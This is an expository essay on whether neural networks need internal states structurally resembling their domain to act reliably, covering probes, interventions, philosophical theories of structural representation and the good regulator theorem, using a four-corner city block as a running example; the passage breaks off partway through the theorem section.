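# Whether internal representations in neural networks must resemble the structure of their domain to support reliable action

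## What it means for a network's internal states to resemble a domain

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, often billions of them, but nobody specifies what the intermediate results stand for. It is an open question whether a network that plays a board game or gives directions through a city contains anything that corresponds to the board or the streets, and whether it needs such a thing to do the job well.

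A long tradition holds that reliable action requires internal states that resemble the domain. On structural-resemblance accounts, which philosophers developed for minds and brains, a system acts well because it uses internal structures that mirror the relations in its domain. Conant and Ashby interpreted their 1970 theorem about regulators in much the same way. The question has practical consequences for anyone who inspects networks. If competent action required resemblance, an investigator who knew the domain would know what to look for in the network, and could treat its absence as a warning about how the network would behave in new situations. If it does not, a network may act competently using states that look nothing like its domain, and an investigator searching for the domain's structure may find a resemblance that plays no part in the network's behaviour.

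### Activations, probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, one can treat an activation of n numbers as a point in a space of n dimensions. Two activations can then be near each other or far apart, and the step from one to the other has a direction. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, compute a separate activation for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image).

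Individual neurons frequently respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has independent directions, so the features overlap and interfere. A feature here is a direction, or some other shape in the space, that corresponds to a concept. The survey still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts without it. If the hypothesis is right, a network's layout of some streets may share its directions with many other features, and the plain distance between two activations will reflect those features as well as the streets.

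To find out what an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a given quantity from the activations. They usually use a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, because a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself or fit noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. A small difference means that the probe's own capacity could account for its success.

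Even then, a good probe score shows only that information is available in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe of the speech model wav2vec2 recovers the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. These scores don't measure how much either kind of information shapes the activations or show what the model does with it.

For that, researchers need an intervention, an edit to a network's activations that they make to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. One kind removes information. If a probe finds a quantity along the direction w, the edit replaces the activation h with

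h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which deletes everything in h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. Another kind, activation patching, copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output shifts towards the first input's answer, the copied part carried something that the network uses. A null result is weaker evidence, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

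### Resemblance between relations

A traveller moves around a single city block with four corners. Corners A and B lie on First Street, and D and C lie on Second Street. A and D share the west avenue, and B and C share the east one. From any corner, the traveller can take a street walk to the other corner on the same street or an avenue walk to the other corner on the same avenue. A network receives the traveller's position and destination and outputs one of these two moves.

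In first-order resemblance, a representation shares a property with what it represents, as a red picture shares a colour with a red door. For the block, this would mean four pieces of the network laid out in a square, which nobody expects to find. In second-order resemblance, the relations among representations share a pattern with the relations among the things they represent. The idea goes back to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) restates their 1970 example, in which the mental representation of a square need not be square but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, closeness in activation space might stand for adjacency on the ground or similarity in meaning.

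A structural correspondence is a mapping from inner states to things in a domain under which relations among the states match relations among the things. Suppose that the network encodes each corner with two numbers:

- A = (−1, 1) and B = (1, 1)
- D = (−1, −1) and C = (1, −1)

Each corner has its own code, neighbouring corners have codes 2 units apart, and diagonally opposite corners have codes about 2.83 units apart. This is an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves every relation under consideration. It is an isomorphism only with respect to a chosen list of relations, because the code preserves adjacency but does not represent traffic or shop fronts.

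A homomorphism is looser because it may merge several domain states into one and so lose detail. For example, a network could keep only the second number, which is 1 on First Street and −1 on Second Street. A street walk then leaves the inner state unchanged, an avenue walk flips it, and the network still correctly tracks which street the traveller is on. Merging A with B while keeping C and D apart would not work, because an avenue walk from the merged state would lead sometimes to D and sometimes to C, and the inner state could not determine which. Losing detail need not be a defect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a good internal state as one that preserves answers to the questions relevant to a task, without having to reproduce every observation.

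### Four grades of claim

When researchers report that a network "has a map" of the block, they may be making any of four claims.

1. Decodability. A probe can read the traveller's corner from the activations.
2. Matching geometry. Distances or adjacencies among the inner states match those among the corners.
3. Matching dynamics. When the traveller moves, the inner state changes in step, so that encoding a corner and then updating the code gives the same result as making the move and then encoding the new corner.
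4. Exploitation. The network uses the match to choose moves, and its success depends on the match holding.

The claim about dynamics has a compact form. Write e for the encoding, s for a corner, m for a move and u for the network's update. Then

e(move(s, m)) = u(e(s), m).

With the two-number code, a street walk flips the sign of the first number. Encoding A as (−1, 1) and then flipping the sign gives (1, 1). Walking from A to B and then encoding B also gives (1, 1). *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023), a mathematical study of what chains of recurrent neurons can compute, uses an equation of the same form to define a homomorphism between any two systems that change over time, and also requires the mapping to be continuous.

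A network can meet a higher one of these grades without meeting all the lower ones. Suppose the network instead encodes the corners with four switches, exactly one of which is on, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Decoding is perfect, but the geometry fails because all the codes are equally far apart, which puts A no nearer to its neighbour B than to C across the block. The dynamics can still match exactly, because the network can represent a street walk by swapping the first switch with the second and the third with the fourth.

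The switches also show why probes need controls. A linear probe can read each corner's position on the street map from the four switches, but it can read a false map, with B and C swapped, just as well. No linear probe can produce the false map exactly from the two-number code, so success with the true map is evidence about how the network has laid out the corners only when the probe reads that code.

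Testing whether the network exploits the correspondence requires an intervention. Suppose the traveller is at A and the destination is D, so the correct output is an avenue walk. An experimenter then replaces the internal code for A with the code for C. If the network uses its map to choose moves, the output should change to a street walk, the correct way from C to D. A change to some other output would show that the activation matters, but not that the correspondence does.

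### Matches without use

Information can be decodable from a network's activations without being used, as in a transformer that counts objects in images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained probes to read the total count from the transformer's activations and also patched activations between images with different counts. In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those tokens left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying an object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers a separate summary token has already collected what it needs, so the count at the objects' positions remains but is no longer needed.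 They studied one small network and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that each property can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

With enough things to compare, some relation among a network's states will match some relation in the world, so resemblance is easy to find. Williams gives an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which the neurons in a brain differ slightly in hue, and the pattern of hues happens to match relations among nearby objects, but nothing in the brain responds to the hues. A brain might also use a relation among its states that matches something irrelevant to its behavior. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances among its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids explains none of the frog's success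 in catching flies.

A network's resemblance to a structure can also arise as a by-product, not just by chance. If two structures in the world match each other, a network that exploits its match with one will also match the other. Williams raises this possibility about language models whose activations for colour words mirror human colour perception, since the statistics of how people use colour words mirror it too.

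Cowley and colleagues measured a geometrical match between two sets of representations in a small language model from Google. They collected activations for 18 expressions for water in various conditions, from ice to boiling water, and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They worked out which steps between pairs of water expressions resembled one another, did the same for the corresponding temperatures, and compared the two patterns. The rank correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. The water steps were almost at right angles to the corresponding temperature steps, so the two sets shared a pattern of relations but not a direction for "warmer". However, both patterns are inside the model, and the comparison relies on temperatures that the researchers assigned to the water expressions. They suggest that the arrangement lets the model compare the two domains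 easily. This is plausible, but the correlation alone does not show that the model ever makes the comparison.

A network's internal states can also change in step with the domain without affecting the output. Suppose one half of a layer records the traveller's corner and updates it correctly for the streets at every move, but the later layers take input only from the other half, which holds a memorised list of trips and first moves. Replacing the code for A with the code for C in the first half would not change the output.

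Experiments can provide evidence that a network uses relations between its states as well as single states. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted a vector from a language model as it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. The model then tended to produce those countries' capitals, such as Beijing for China. The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so this vector is at most part of the mechanism. But this is the kind of result needed to support the claim of exploitation, since the model's output depended on a relation between activations.

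### What counts as reliable action

Reliable action is success over a stated range of situations, including unfamiliar ones, and the word "reliable" means little without that range. Huang and Chang's counting network was 100% accurate on images it had not seen in training, but all of those images showed black squares and rectangles aligned to a grid. The score is no evidence of how well the network would count apples in photographs, which would be out of distribution (unlike anything in its training).

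The block has only twelve possible trips from one corner to another, and a table with an entry for each is as reliable as any map for those trips. But if the city closes First Street between A and B, the table still sends a traveller from A to B along the closed street, while a system that uses the layout and registers the closure can find the way round through D and C. Adding 48 entries to the table would cover the cases in which one side of the block is closed. This is manageable for four corners but infeasible for a whole city with any combination of closures, which is why the claim that reliable action needs resemblance is appealing. The block is too small to settle whether a compact set of rules could do the same work without a map.

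### A definition of "world model"

Researchers often frame this question as whether a network has a "world model", but they disagree on what the term means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of the images it generates, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. The survey itself mainly uses the term in a strong sense, for a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action, which is close to matching the domain's dynamics.

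Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a weaker sense, which covers states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. They split the network into early layers, f₁, which turn an input into an activation, and later layers, f₂, which turn the activation into an output. The world produces the input through some process of observation, α, such as a camera. The activation contains a world model M if there is a simple function g, typically a linear probe, and a simple description of the world, φ₁, such that

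φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

For the block, φ₁ maps the traveller's actual situation to a corner. The equation holds if photographing the scene, running the early layers and applying the probe always gives that corner. Both functions must be simple, because otherwise almost any activation would contain a model of almost anything.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it from the input. This excludes a network that receives the name of the corner as a word. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output, which excludes a network whose task is to report the corner. A "local" world model holds only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that general-purpose systems contain only local world models.

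The condition closest to exploitation is that the model be "causal", meaning that some aspect of the output, such as the chosen move, must follow from the model. Their example is a network that predicts the next character in product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and when researchers fixed its value at zero or one, the network wrote negative or positive text. That neuron is an indicator, an inner state that represents one condition in the world by covarying with it, as a thermometer reading does. The network uses the neuron, though that condition has hardly any structure for it to mirror.

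In terms of the four grades, the basic definition is a restricted form of decodability. It does not require matching geometry, since the four switches satisfy it with a linear probe, and it sets no condition on dynamics. The causal condition ties M to behaviour whether or not that behaviour succeeds, so a network that always sent the traveller away from the destination could satisfy it. Success does not establish a world model in this sense either. Li and colleagues point out that a table of move sequences could predict every board in noughts and crosses, and they see no use in calling the table a model of the game. They also accept approximate matches in practice, so a network can contain a world model by their definition even if part of its performance comes from rules of thumb.

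## Theories that explain cognition by structural resemblance

Li and colleagues' causal condition connects a world model to a network's output, whether or not that output is good. Philosophers of mind have been more interested in successful action. Those who hold structural-resemblance theories claim that a system would act less successfully if its inner states matched the world less closely. Their definitions apply to any mechanism with inner states, including a neural network.

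### From small-scale models to a definition

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of the world in its head. The organism can try out an action on the model and reject that action if the result is bad, without suffering the consequences. The model needs only what Shepard and Chipman called second-order resemblance, in which the relations among representations match the relations among the things they represent, so it does not have to look like the world.

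The philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1989 how a computer could run a model of this kind. A program in inner state s receives an input i and moves to a new state o by a rule f:

o = f(i, s).

Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* illustrates this with a shop's program that subtracts the goods sold from the goods in stock to get the goods left. The program's change of state mirrors the change in the storeroom, so the owner can find out what a sale would leave before making it. This is the third of the four grades, matching dynamics. According to *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, most later notions of structural representation build on Cummins and on 1990 work by the psychologist Gallistel. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer wrote of "surrogative reasoning", in which people work on a stand-in, such as a scale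 drawing, and apply the results to the real thing. This works because the two share a structure.

O'Brien and Opie published a precise definition in 2004, which Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, quotes. A system of inner objects resembles a system of outer objects if one can pair at least some of the objects, and at least some of the relations, so that whenever an inner relation holds among inner objects, its partner holds among their partners. The words "at least some" allow for partial resemblance. The philosopher Nicholas Shea later gave a version in which the match runs both ways. In the notation of Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, f maps inner states to things, V is a relation among the states, H is a relation among the things, and for every pair of states

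V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

A road map that leaves out some roads between its towns can satisfy O'Brien and Opie's definition, since every line on it stands for a real road. It does not satisfy Shea's definition unless H is a narrower relation between towns, such as being joined by a main road.

### Success that depends on similarity

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked what an inner state must do to count as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates this question with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Nephrons and hormones already explain the filtering, so the physiologist has to show what representation adds. For Ramsey, a representation must be about something, it must be able to misrepresent that thing, and what it is about must be relevant to what it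 causes. He argued that an inner model can meet these requirements because a system uses it as a stand-in for something outside. He denied that an indicator, which only triggers a response, represents anything.

Ramsey also thought that explanations based on neural networks rarely if ever appeal to inner models. Morgan disagrees because much research on networks assumes that a trained network embodies the structure of its task. Neither position establishes what any particular network contains.

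Paweł Gładziejewski turned Ramsey's idea into four conditions, which Facchin lists in his paper on generative models. An inner state R is a structural representation of a target T only if:

1. R is structurally similar to T.
2. R guides the system's actions towards T.
3. R can still guide them when it is decoupled from T.
4. The system can detect errors in R.

A representation is weakly decoupled from its target if the representation itself has no causal contact with the target, and strongly decoupled if the whole system has none, as when someone plans a walk through a city on another continent.

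Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, read the second condition causally. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's test, on which one variable causes another if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on the first alone would change the second. The degree of similarity therefore causes the degree of success if worsening the match lowers performance and improving it raises performance. They imagine an experimenter who distorts the map that place cells form in a rat's hippocampus while the rat is in a familiar maze. If the rat exploits the map's similarity to the maze, it should become worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

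Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's similarity to the maze is causally relevant to the rat's success, in reply to the objection that only the map's structure has any effect. On their view, the map's structure determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. If someone rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find the food again. The same map can therefore produce success in one maze and failure in another, and only the fit between map and maze predicts which. Similarly, if editing a network's activation changes its output, the experiment shows that the activation affects action. To show that the network exploits the similarity, the experiment would also have to show that the effect on success varies with how well the activation's structure matches the domain.

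In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea proposes that an isomorphism can help determine what an internal state is about only if the system exploits it, which requires that it be usable. As Facchin explains Shea's view, exploitation requires that later processing be systematically sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and that the things and relations those states correspond to matter to the system.

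Facchin separates two questions that theories based on structural resemblance may answer. The status question is why a state represents anything at all, and the content question is why it represents one thing and not another. Gładziejewski's four conditions address status, and O'Brien and Opie's theory mainly addresses content. A theory can answer one question and still need additions to answer the other.

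Williams, following Nirshberg, distinguishes strong structuralism, which holds that only structural correspondence can ground representation, from moderate structuralism, which allows that other relations, such as correlation, can too. On the moderate view, a network could act well using only indicators and still represent its surroundings. Only the strong view comes close to implying that reliable action needs resemblance, and it would still need the premise that reliable action needs representation.

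### Newman's problem and the meaning of "use"

In a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell, the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for appeals to structure. If four coins are each paired with a corner of a city block, and two coins count as "linked" when their corners are adjacent, then links among the coins match adjacency among the corners. This works for any four objects and any relation H among the corners. If f pairs each object with a corner, one can always define a relation V among the objects so that V(v₁, v₂) is true exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) is true. We can therefore learn little more from the bare claim that some correspondence exists than how many objects there are.

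The usual reply is that the system must exploit the resemblance. Being linked has no effect on what the coins do, so no system could rely on it. In a network, later layers must respond to the relation. That requirement alone would not exclude the frog whose brain states happen to match distant asteroids, but Shea's second condition does.

This reply depends on what it means to use a correspondence, and Artiga shows that theorists have meant different things. He arranges the possibilities as increasingly strict definitions:

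- The system uses the individual states, and the correspondence explains why each occurs at the right time.
- The system also uses the relations among the states, so success depends on those relations matching relations in the world.
- In addition, some component of the system responds to the relation itself.
- In addition, the system performs different mathematical operations on the states.

Crickets satisfy the loosest definition of structural resemblance when they flee from bats. A cell in the cricket's ear fires slowly in ordinary noise and, in Artiga's simplified example, 50 times as fast when it detects a bat's ultrasound. The ratio between the two firing rates corresponds to the ratio between low and ultrasonic frequencies. But if a drug raised the ratio of firing rates from 50 to 100, and the cell still fired differently when a bat was present, the cricket would escape just as often,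 because it uses the two firing states and not the ratio between them.

Artiga applies the same test to the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. One hypothesis is that this map-like layout only saves energy by keeping connections short. If so, moving a cell while preserving its connections would not harm vision. Orderly geometry in a neural network could likewise arise for reasons unrelated to its use. Some philosophers have argued that neural networks are homomorphic to their domains, but Artiga says they still have to show that a network performs worse when its internal relations match those of the domain less closely and everything else stays the same.

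Very simple mechanisms can pass this test. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar has an inner connection that matches a real link between flower colour and food. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, bees from a nearby nest may learn to associate pink with nectar. When the paint disappears, that association will no longer help them find food, so they will perform worse because their inner connection matches the world less well. This satisfies Artiga's second definition but probably not the third, because nothing in the bee needs to respond to the strength of the connection as such.

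One hypothesis about vision would satisfy the third definition. It holds that cells for "round" and "yellow" fire in synchrony when both properties belong to one object, and that other cells detect the synchrony. The fourth covers an animal that stores a snapshot of the scene around a food source, compares it with what it sees later, and moves to reduce the difference.

The two codes for the city block fall on different sides of these lines. A network that encodes corners with four switches and looks up each move in a table uses only the individual codes. A network with the two-number code could instead subtract its position from its destination, then take a street walk if the first number of the result is larger in size than the second, and an avenue walk otherwise. From A to D it computes

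(−1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (0, −2)

and correctly takes an avenue walk. This network computes with the relation between the codes, and its success depends on that relation matching the layout of the streets.

### Whether indicators are structural representations too

A thermostat contains a two-metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. The strip is a standard example of an indicator, but its possible shapes are also ordered in the same way as the possible temperatures. Morgan argues that anything that qualifies as a structural representation also qualifies as an indicator, and vice versa. Nirshberg and Shapiro treat indicators as a limiting case of structural representations. Facchin argued in 2021 that even an on–off sensor on a garage door resembles its target, because its states follow one another in the same order as the arrivals and departures it registers,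 and that a sensor without this resemblance would not indicate anything.

If these critics are right, the claim that reliable action needs structural representation is much weaker and much less interesting. A network with many separate indicators would meet the requirement as well as one with a map.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat does not depend on resemblance among its states. Suppose someone rebuilds its metal strip so that the shape at 33 °C is closer to the shape at 17 °C than to the shape at 34 °C. The thermostat still works, provided that each shape occurs at its own temperature and sets the furnace correctly. By contrast, rearranging the towns on a map would ruin the map. This test is harder to run on a neural network, because later layers take weighted sums of an activation, so moving the activation usually changes its effects too.

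Their second reply concerns control. Someone who crosses a city by a familiar route, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, only reacts to the city. A newcomer who follows satellite navigation is guided by what happens inside the navigation system. A structural representation can therefore work offline, when its target is absent, in the future or merely possible. The mechanism transforms the representation, uses the result to choose an action, and succeeds to the degree that the transformation resembles what would really happen. Error is graded, since a slightly distorted map can lead to a slightly longer route, whereas an on–off detector is either right or wrong on each occasion.

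Morgan objects that offline use belongs to mental models, such as those involved in memory and imagination, and that theorists have confused these with structural representations, which he also finds in plants. Facchin's survey adds that some indicators, though not all, can work while decoupled from their targets and allow the system to detect errors. Artiga worries that once a theory adds a condition such as offline use, that condition may explain cognition in place of the resemblance. Offline use does separate planning from reacting, but the first reply is more useful for deciding whether action depends on resemblance, because it points to something one can test in each system.

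### One term for several structures

Facchin suspects that some of this disagreement arises because philosophers use "structural representation" for four different things.

| Conception | What matches the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The arrangement of parts within one state | A map of Europe |
| Structural simulation | The transitions between computational states | The program that subtracts sales from stock |
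| Structural space | The ordering of all the states an indicator can take | The heights of a thermometer's mercury |
| Structural dynamics | The order in which states occur over time | The garage-door sensor |

Facchin now uses these distinctions to reject his own 2021 argument. Gładziejewski's conditions concern the arrangement within a single state, but the garage-door sensor resembles its target only across a sequence of states.

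The two-number code for corner A, (−1, 1), has no parts that represent streets. Only the four codes together capture the layout of the block, so they form what Facchin calls a structural space. O'Brien and Opie, and Paul Churchland, located resemblance at this level, in the space of all the states a network can take. A network that held the whole street plan in one activation would have a structural map. It could plan around a closure by working on that activation, while a network with a structural space would need some further mechanism to use the codes for the other corners.

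The philosopher Corey Maley claims that structural representation is analog representation, in which some magnitude of the representation rises and falls with the quantity represented, as the height of mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. This account fits structural spaces well but simulations less well because, as Facchin points out, a computer may let the string "10101" stand for a smaller quantity than "101" and still compute correctly. The four-switch code for the block can likewise match the traveller's moves exactly without any magnitude that grows or shrinks with position. If Maley is right, such systems do not have structural representations, and anyone who thinks that matching dynamics explains their success would need another name for what these systems have.

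### Partial resemblance and error

Useful maps leave things out, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that greater similarity leads to greater success only within a range. Beyond some point, added similarity takes more time and computation than it saves. A statistical model that fits its data too closely also picks up chance patterns in the data and predicts less well.

The relations that count are the ones the network exploits. Doubling the first number of every code for the block makes the streets twice as long as the avenues in activation space, but the network that subtracts codes still chooses a correct move on every trip. Its choices depend on which corners share a street or an avenue, not on the ratio of the distances.

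One can also work out how much distortion this network tolerates. Suppose every number in every code may be wrong by up to δ. For two corners on the same street, the first number of the difference is then at least 2 − 2δ in size and the second at most 2δ. The network is sure to choose correctly as long as

2 − 2δ > 2δ, or δ < 0.5,

and the same bound holds for corners on the same avenue. With errors of 0.6 it can fail. If A becomes (−0.4, 1.6) and B becomes (0.4, 0.4), the difference from A to B is (0.8, −1.2), and the network wrongly takes an avenue walk. An experimenter who shifted each number by only 0.3 would see no loss of success and might conclude that the network ignores the geometry. To detect exploitation, the distortion has to be large enough to matter to the task.

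Theories in which fit determines content face a deeper problem in explaining error. If a state represents whatever it fits, it can never be wrong. A bad map of Paris would be a perfect map of some other possible city. To allow for misrepresentation, a theory needs something other than present fit to determine what a map represents. Cummins (1996) distinguished a representation's content from the target a system applies it to, so that error is a mismatch between the two.

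Shea instead defines success by history. As Williams explains, he counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or sustain the behaviour, through natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small dark flying things because such things have usually been nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. On this approach, a map's target depends on past success and its accuracy depends on how well it matches that target now, so a map can have a target and still misrepresent it.

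Gładziejewski's fourth condition is that the system itself can detect its errors, not just that an outside observer can describe them. Mamak and Milkowski, in *Meaning from matching*, suggest that a mechanism can exploit several correspondences at once and check them for inconsistencies. For example, a traveller might compare a remembered layout with the view of the street. A network with only one source of information about its position would have nothing to compare that information with.

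### Whether a text-only model can exploit a match with the world

Williams applies these ideas to language models that receive and produce only text. He begins with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone learns the form of language but not its meaning.

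Williams says the example is most persuasive if only causal or informational contact can connect an inner state to a thing. Structural correspondence seems to offer another way to connect them, since a model's states could mirror relations among things it has never encountered. He assumes for the sake of argument that some theory of this kind is correct and asks what it would imply.

Finding a correspondence between a model's states and the world is not enough, because it could be a coincidence or the result of a match with the statistics of language. Williams therefore asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relations among the model's states, and whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match the world. The second question raises the octopus problem again, because if the model's whole task is to turn text into text, it is unclear how its success could depend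 on the world.

Whether a model succeeds can depend on how we describe its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but few people had heard the news. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Following Shea, Williams uses the model's training to choose between the two descriptions. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to the actual one, so the training rewards probable text even when it is false. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People's preferences between answers are used to train a second network, whose scores guide the model's further training. Williams argues that because people choose answers partly for being honest and helpful, models trained this way can acquire tasks that include telling the truth.

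However, human feedback ties a model's success to the facts only as far as the people giving it know or check them. In the Kraków example, most of them would still prefer "Warsaw" because they believe it to be true.

Williams thinks that even a model with only pre-training could exploit a match with the world. Asked to write as someone who is bad at geography, the model might start from the real relations between countries and capitals, then shift its answer towards a likely mistake. Alternatively, it might rely directly on which country and city names tend to occur together. Both mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from the task description which one the model uses.

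Williams proposes an intervention to test whether a language model benefits more when its internal geometry resembles geography or word statistics. The two differ in places, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". An experimenter could adjust a layer's geometry to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance means better text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and more appropriate and true answers for a model trained on human feedback.

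An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes close to this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models' activations for city names, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with the correct coordinates. Pushing them away clearly reduced the models' accuracy at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. Williams notes that both models had only pre-training, so on his account the researchers should have scored them on the probability of their answers rather than the truth. The researchers also did not manipulate the match with word statistics, so the experiment does not rule out the rival explanation.

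His argument shows that a text-only model could exploit a correspondence with the world, and it specifies what evidence would show that a model does so. But it gives no reason to think a model must do so to answer well.

### Understanding as compact, reliable modelling

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, approaches the subject from prediction instead of content. He defines "systematic understanding" so that it can apply to people, organisations and machines. A system understands a property p of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

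1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect elements of the model with elements of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive p, at least approximately.

For a neural network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a situation into numbers and the rules that turn the output into a claim about the situation. Freeborn requires them to be in place at deployment and to run automatically. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards may provide evidence about the model, but it does not add to what the system itself can derive.

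Freeborn makes the contrast with memorisation precise by measuring the length of descriptions. Let L(D) be the length of a complete list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one must add to recover the data from the hypothesis. The hypothesis achieves real compression only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A lookup table grows with the number of cases it covers, so it does not compress them. Compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a network may compress its training images by relying on backgrounds that happen to accompany certain objects. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness, which requires the system's prediction to stay about the same when only features irrelevant to p change. Understanding increases with the amount of compression and the range of changes over which predictions hold.

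Resemblance enters with the variety that Freeborn calls structural understanding, which requires a structure-preserving mapping between the model and the target. The mapping need not be an isomorphism, and he expects it usually to be a homomorphism or a partial match that keeps only the relations relevant to p. His example is a student who models the decay of barium nuclei with the equation

dN/dt = −λN,

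where N is the number of nuclei left and λ is a constant. Real nuclei decay at random, so the smooth curve is an idealisation, but it preserves the fact that the expected rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei that remain.

Resemblance is part of the definition here, so the account does not show that robust prediction requires it. Partial resemblance is also easy to achieve. For the city block, a single rule covers all twelve trips: take a street walk if the destination is on the same street, and an avenue walk otherwise. The rule is shorter than the table, and new shop fronts do not affect it. One could say that it preserves a relation in the domain, sharing a street, or that it is a rule of thumb that involves no map. If every compact rule that works counts as a partial resemblance, then reliable action nearly always involves resemblance, but an investigator learns little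 from that. A theory that requires a closer match to the layout makes a riskier claim. The closure of First Street shows the difference, because the rule still sends the traveller from A towards B.

Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often do achieve systematic understanding, but in a fractured form. Their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the domain, and their competence is spread across locally reliable fragments that few general principles unite. He sets language models aside as a harder case because they raise two questions, whether they understand language and, if so, whether that gives them any understanding of the world. For other networks, his hypothesis implies that a search for one complete representation in the domain's natural variables could fail even where the network has captured real structure, and that success in one region of a domain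 is weak evidence of success in another.

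## Theorems on whether a competent agent must model its environment

Unlike Freeborn's definition, a theorem could show that competence requires a model, by assuming only that an agent performs well and deriving that it contains one. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the best-known attempt in 1970. Several later theorems prove more, but their definitions of "model" differ, and none requires the model's geometry to match the environment's.

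### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system can be in various states s, a regulator responds to each state with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. For a heating controller, s could be the weather, r the furnace setting and z the temperature indoors. The regulator may choose among its actions at random. Conant and Ashby counted it as good if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means giving them the lowest possible entropy:

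H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose that in frosty weather the regulator sometimes picks a setting that gives 20 °C and sometimes one that gives 22 °C, and that 20 °C is at least as common overall. If the regulator picked the 20 °C setting more often in frost, 20 °C would become more common and 22 °C rarer, which always lowers the entropy of the outcomes. So a regulator that minimizes this entropy never produces two different outcomes from the same state. It might still alternate between two settings that give the same temperature, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators respond to each state with one fixed action, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby interpreted h as a kind of homomorphism from the system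 to the regulator, and therefore as a model.

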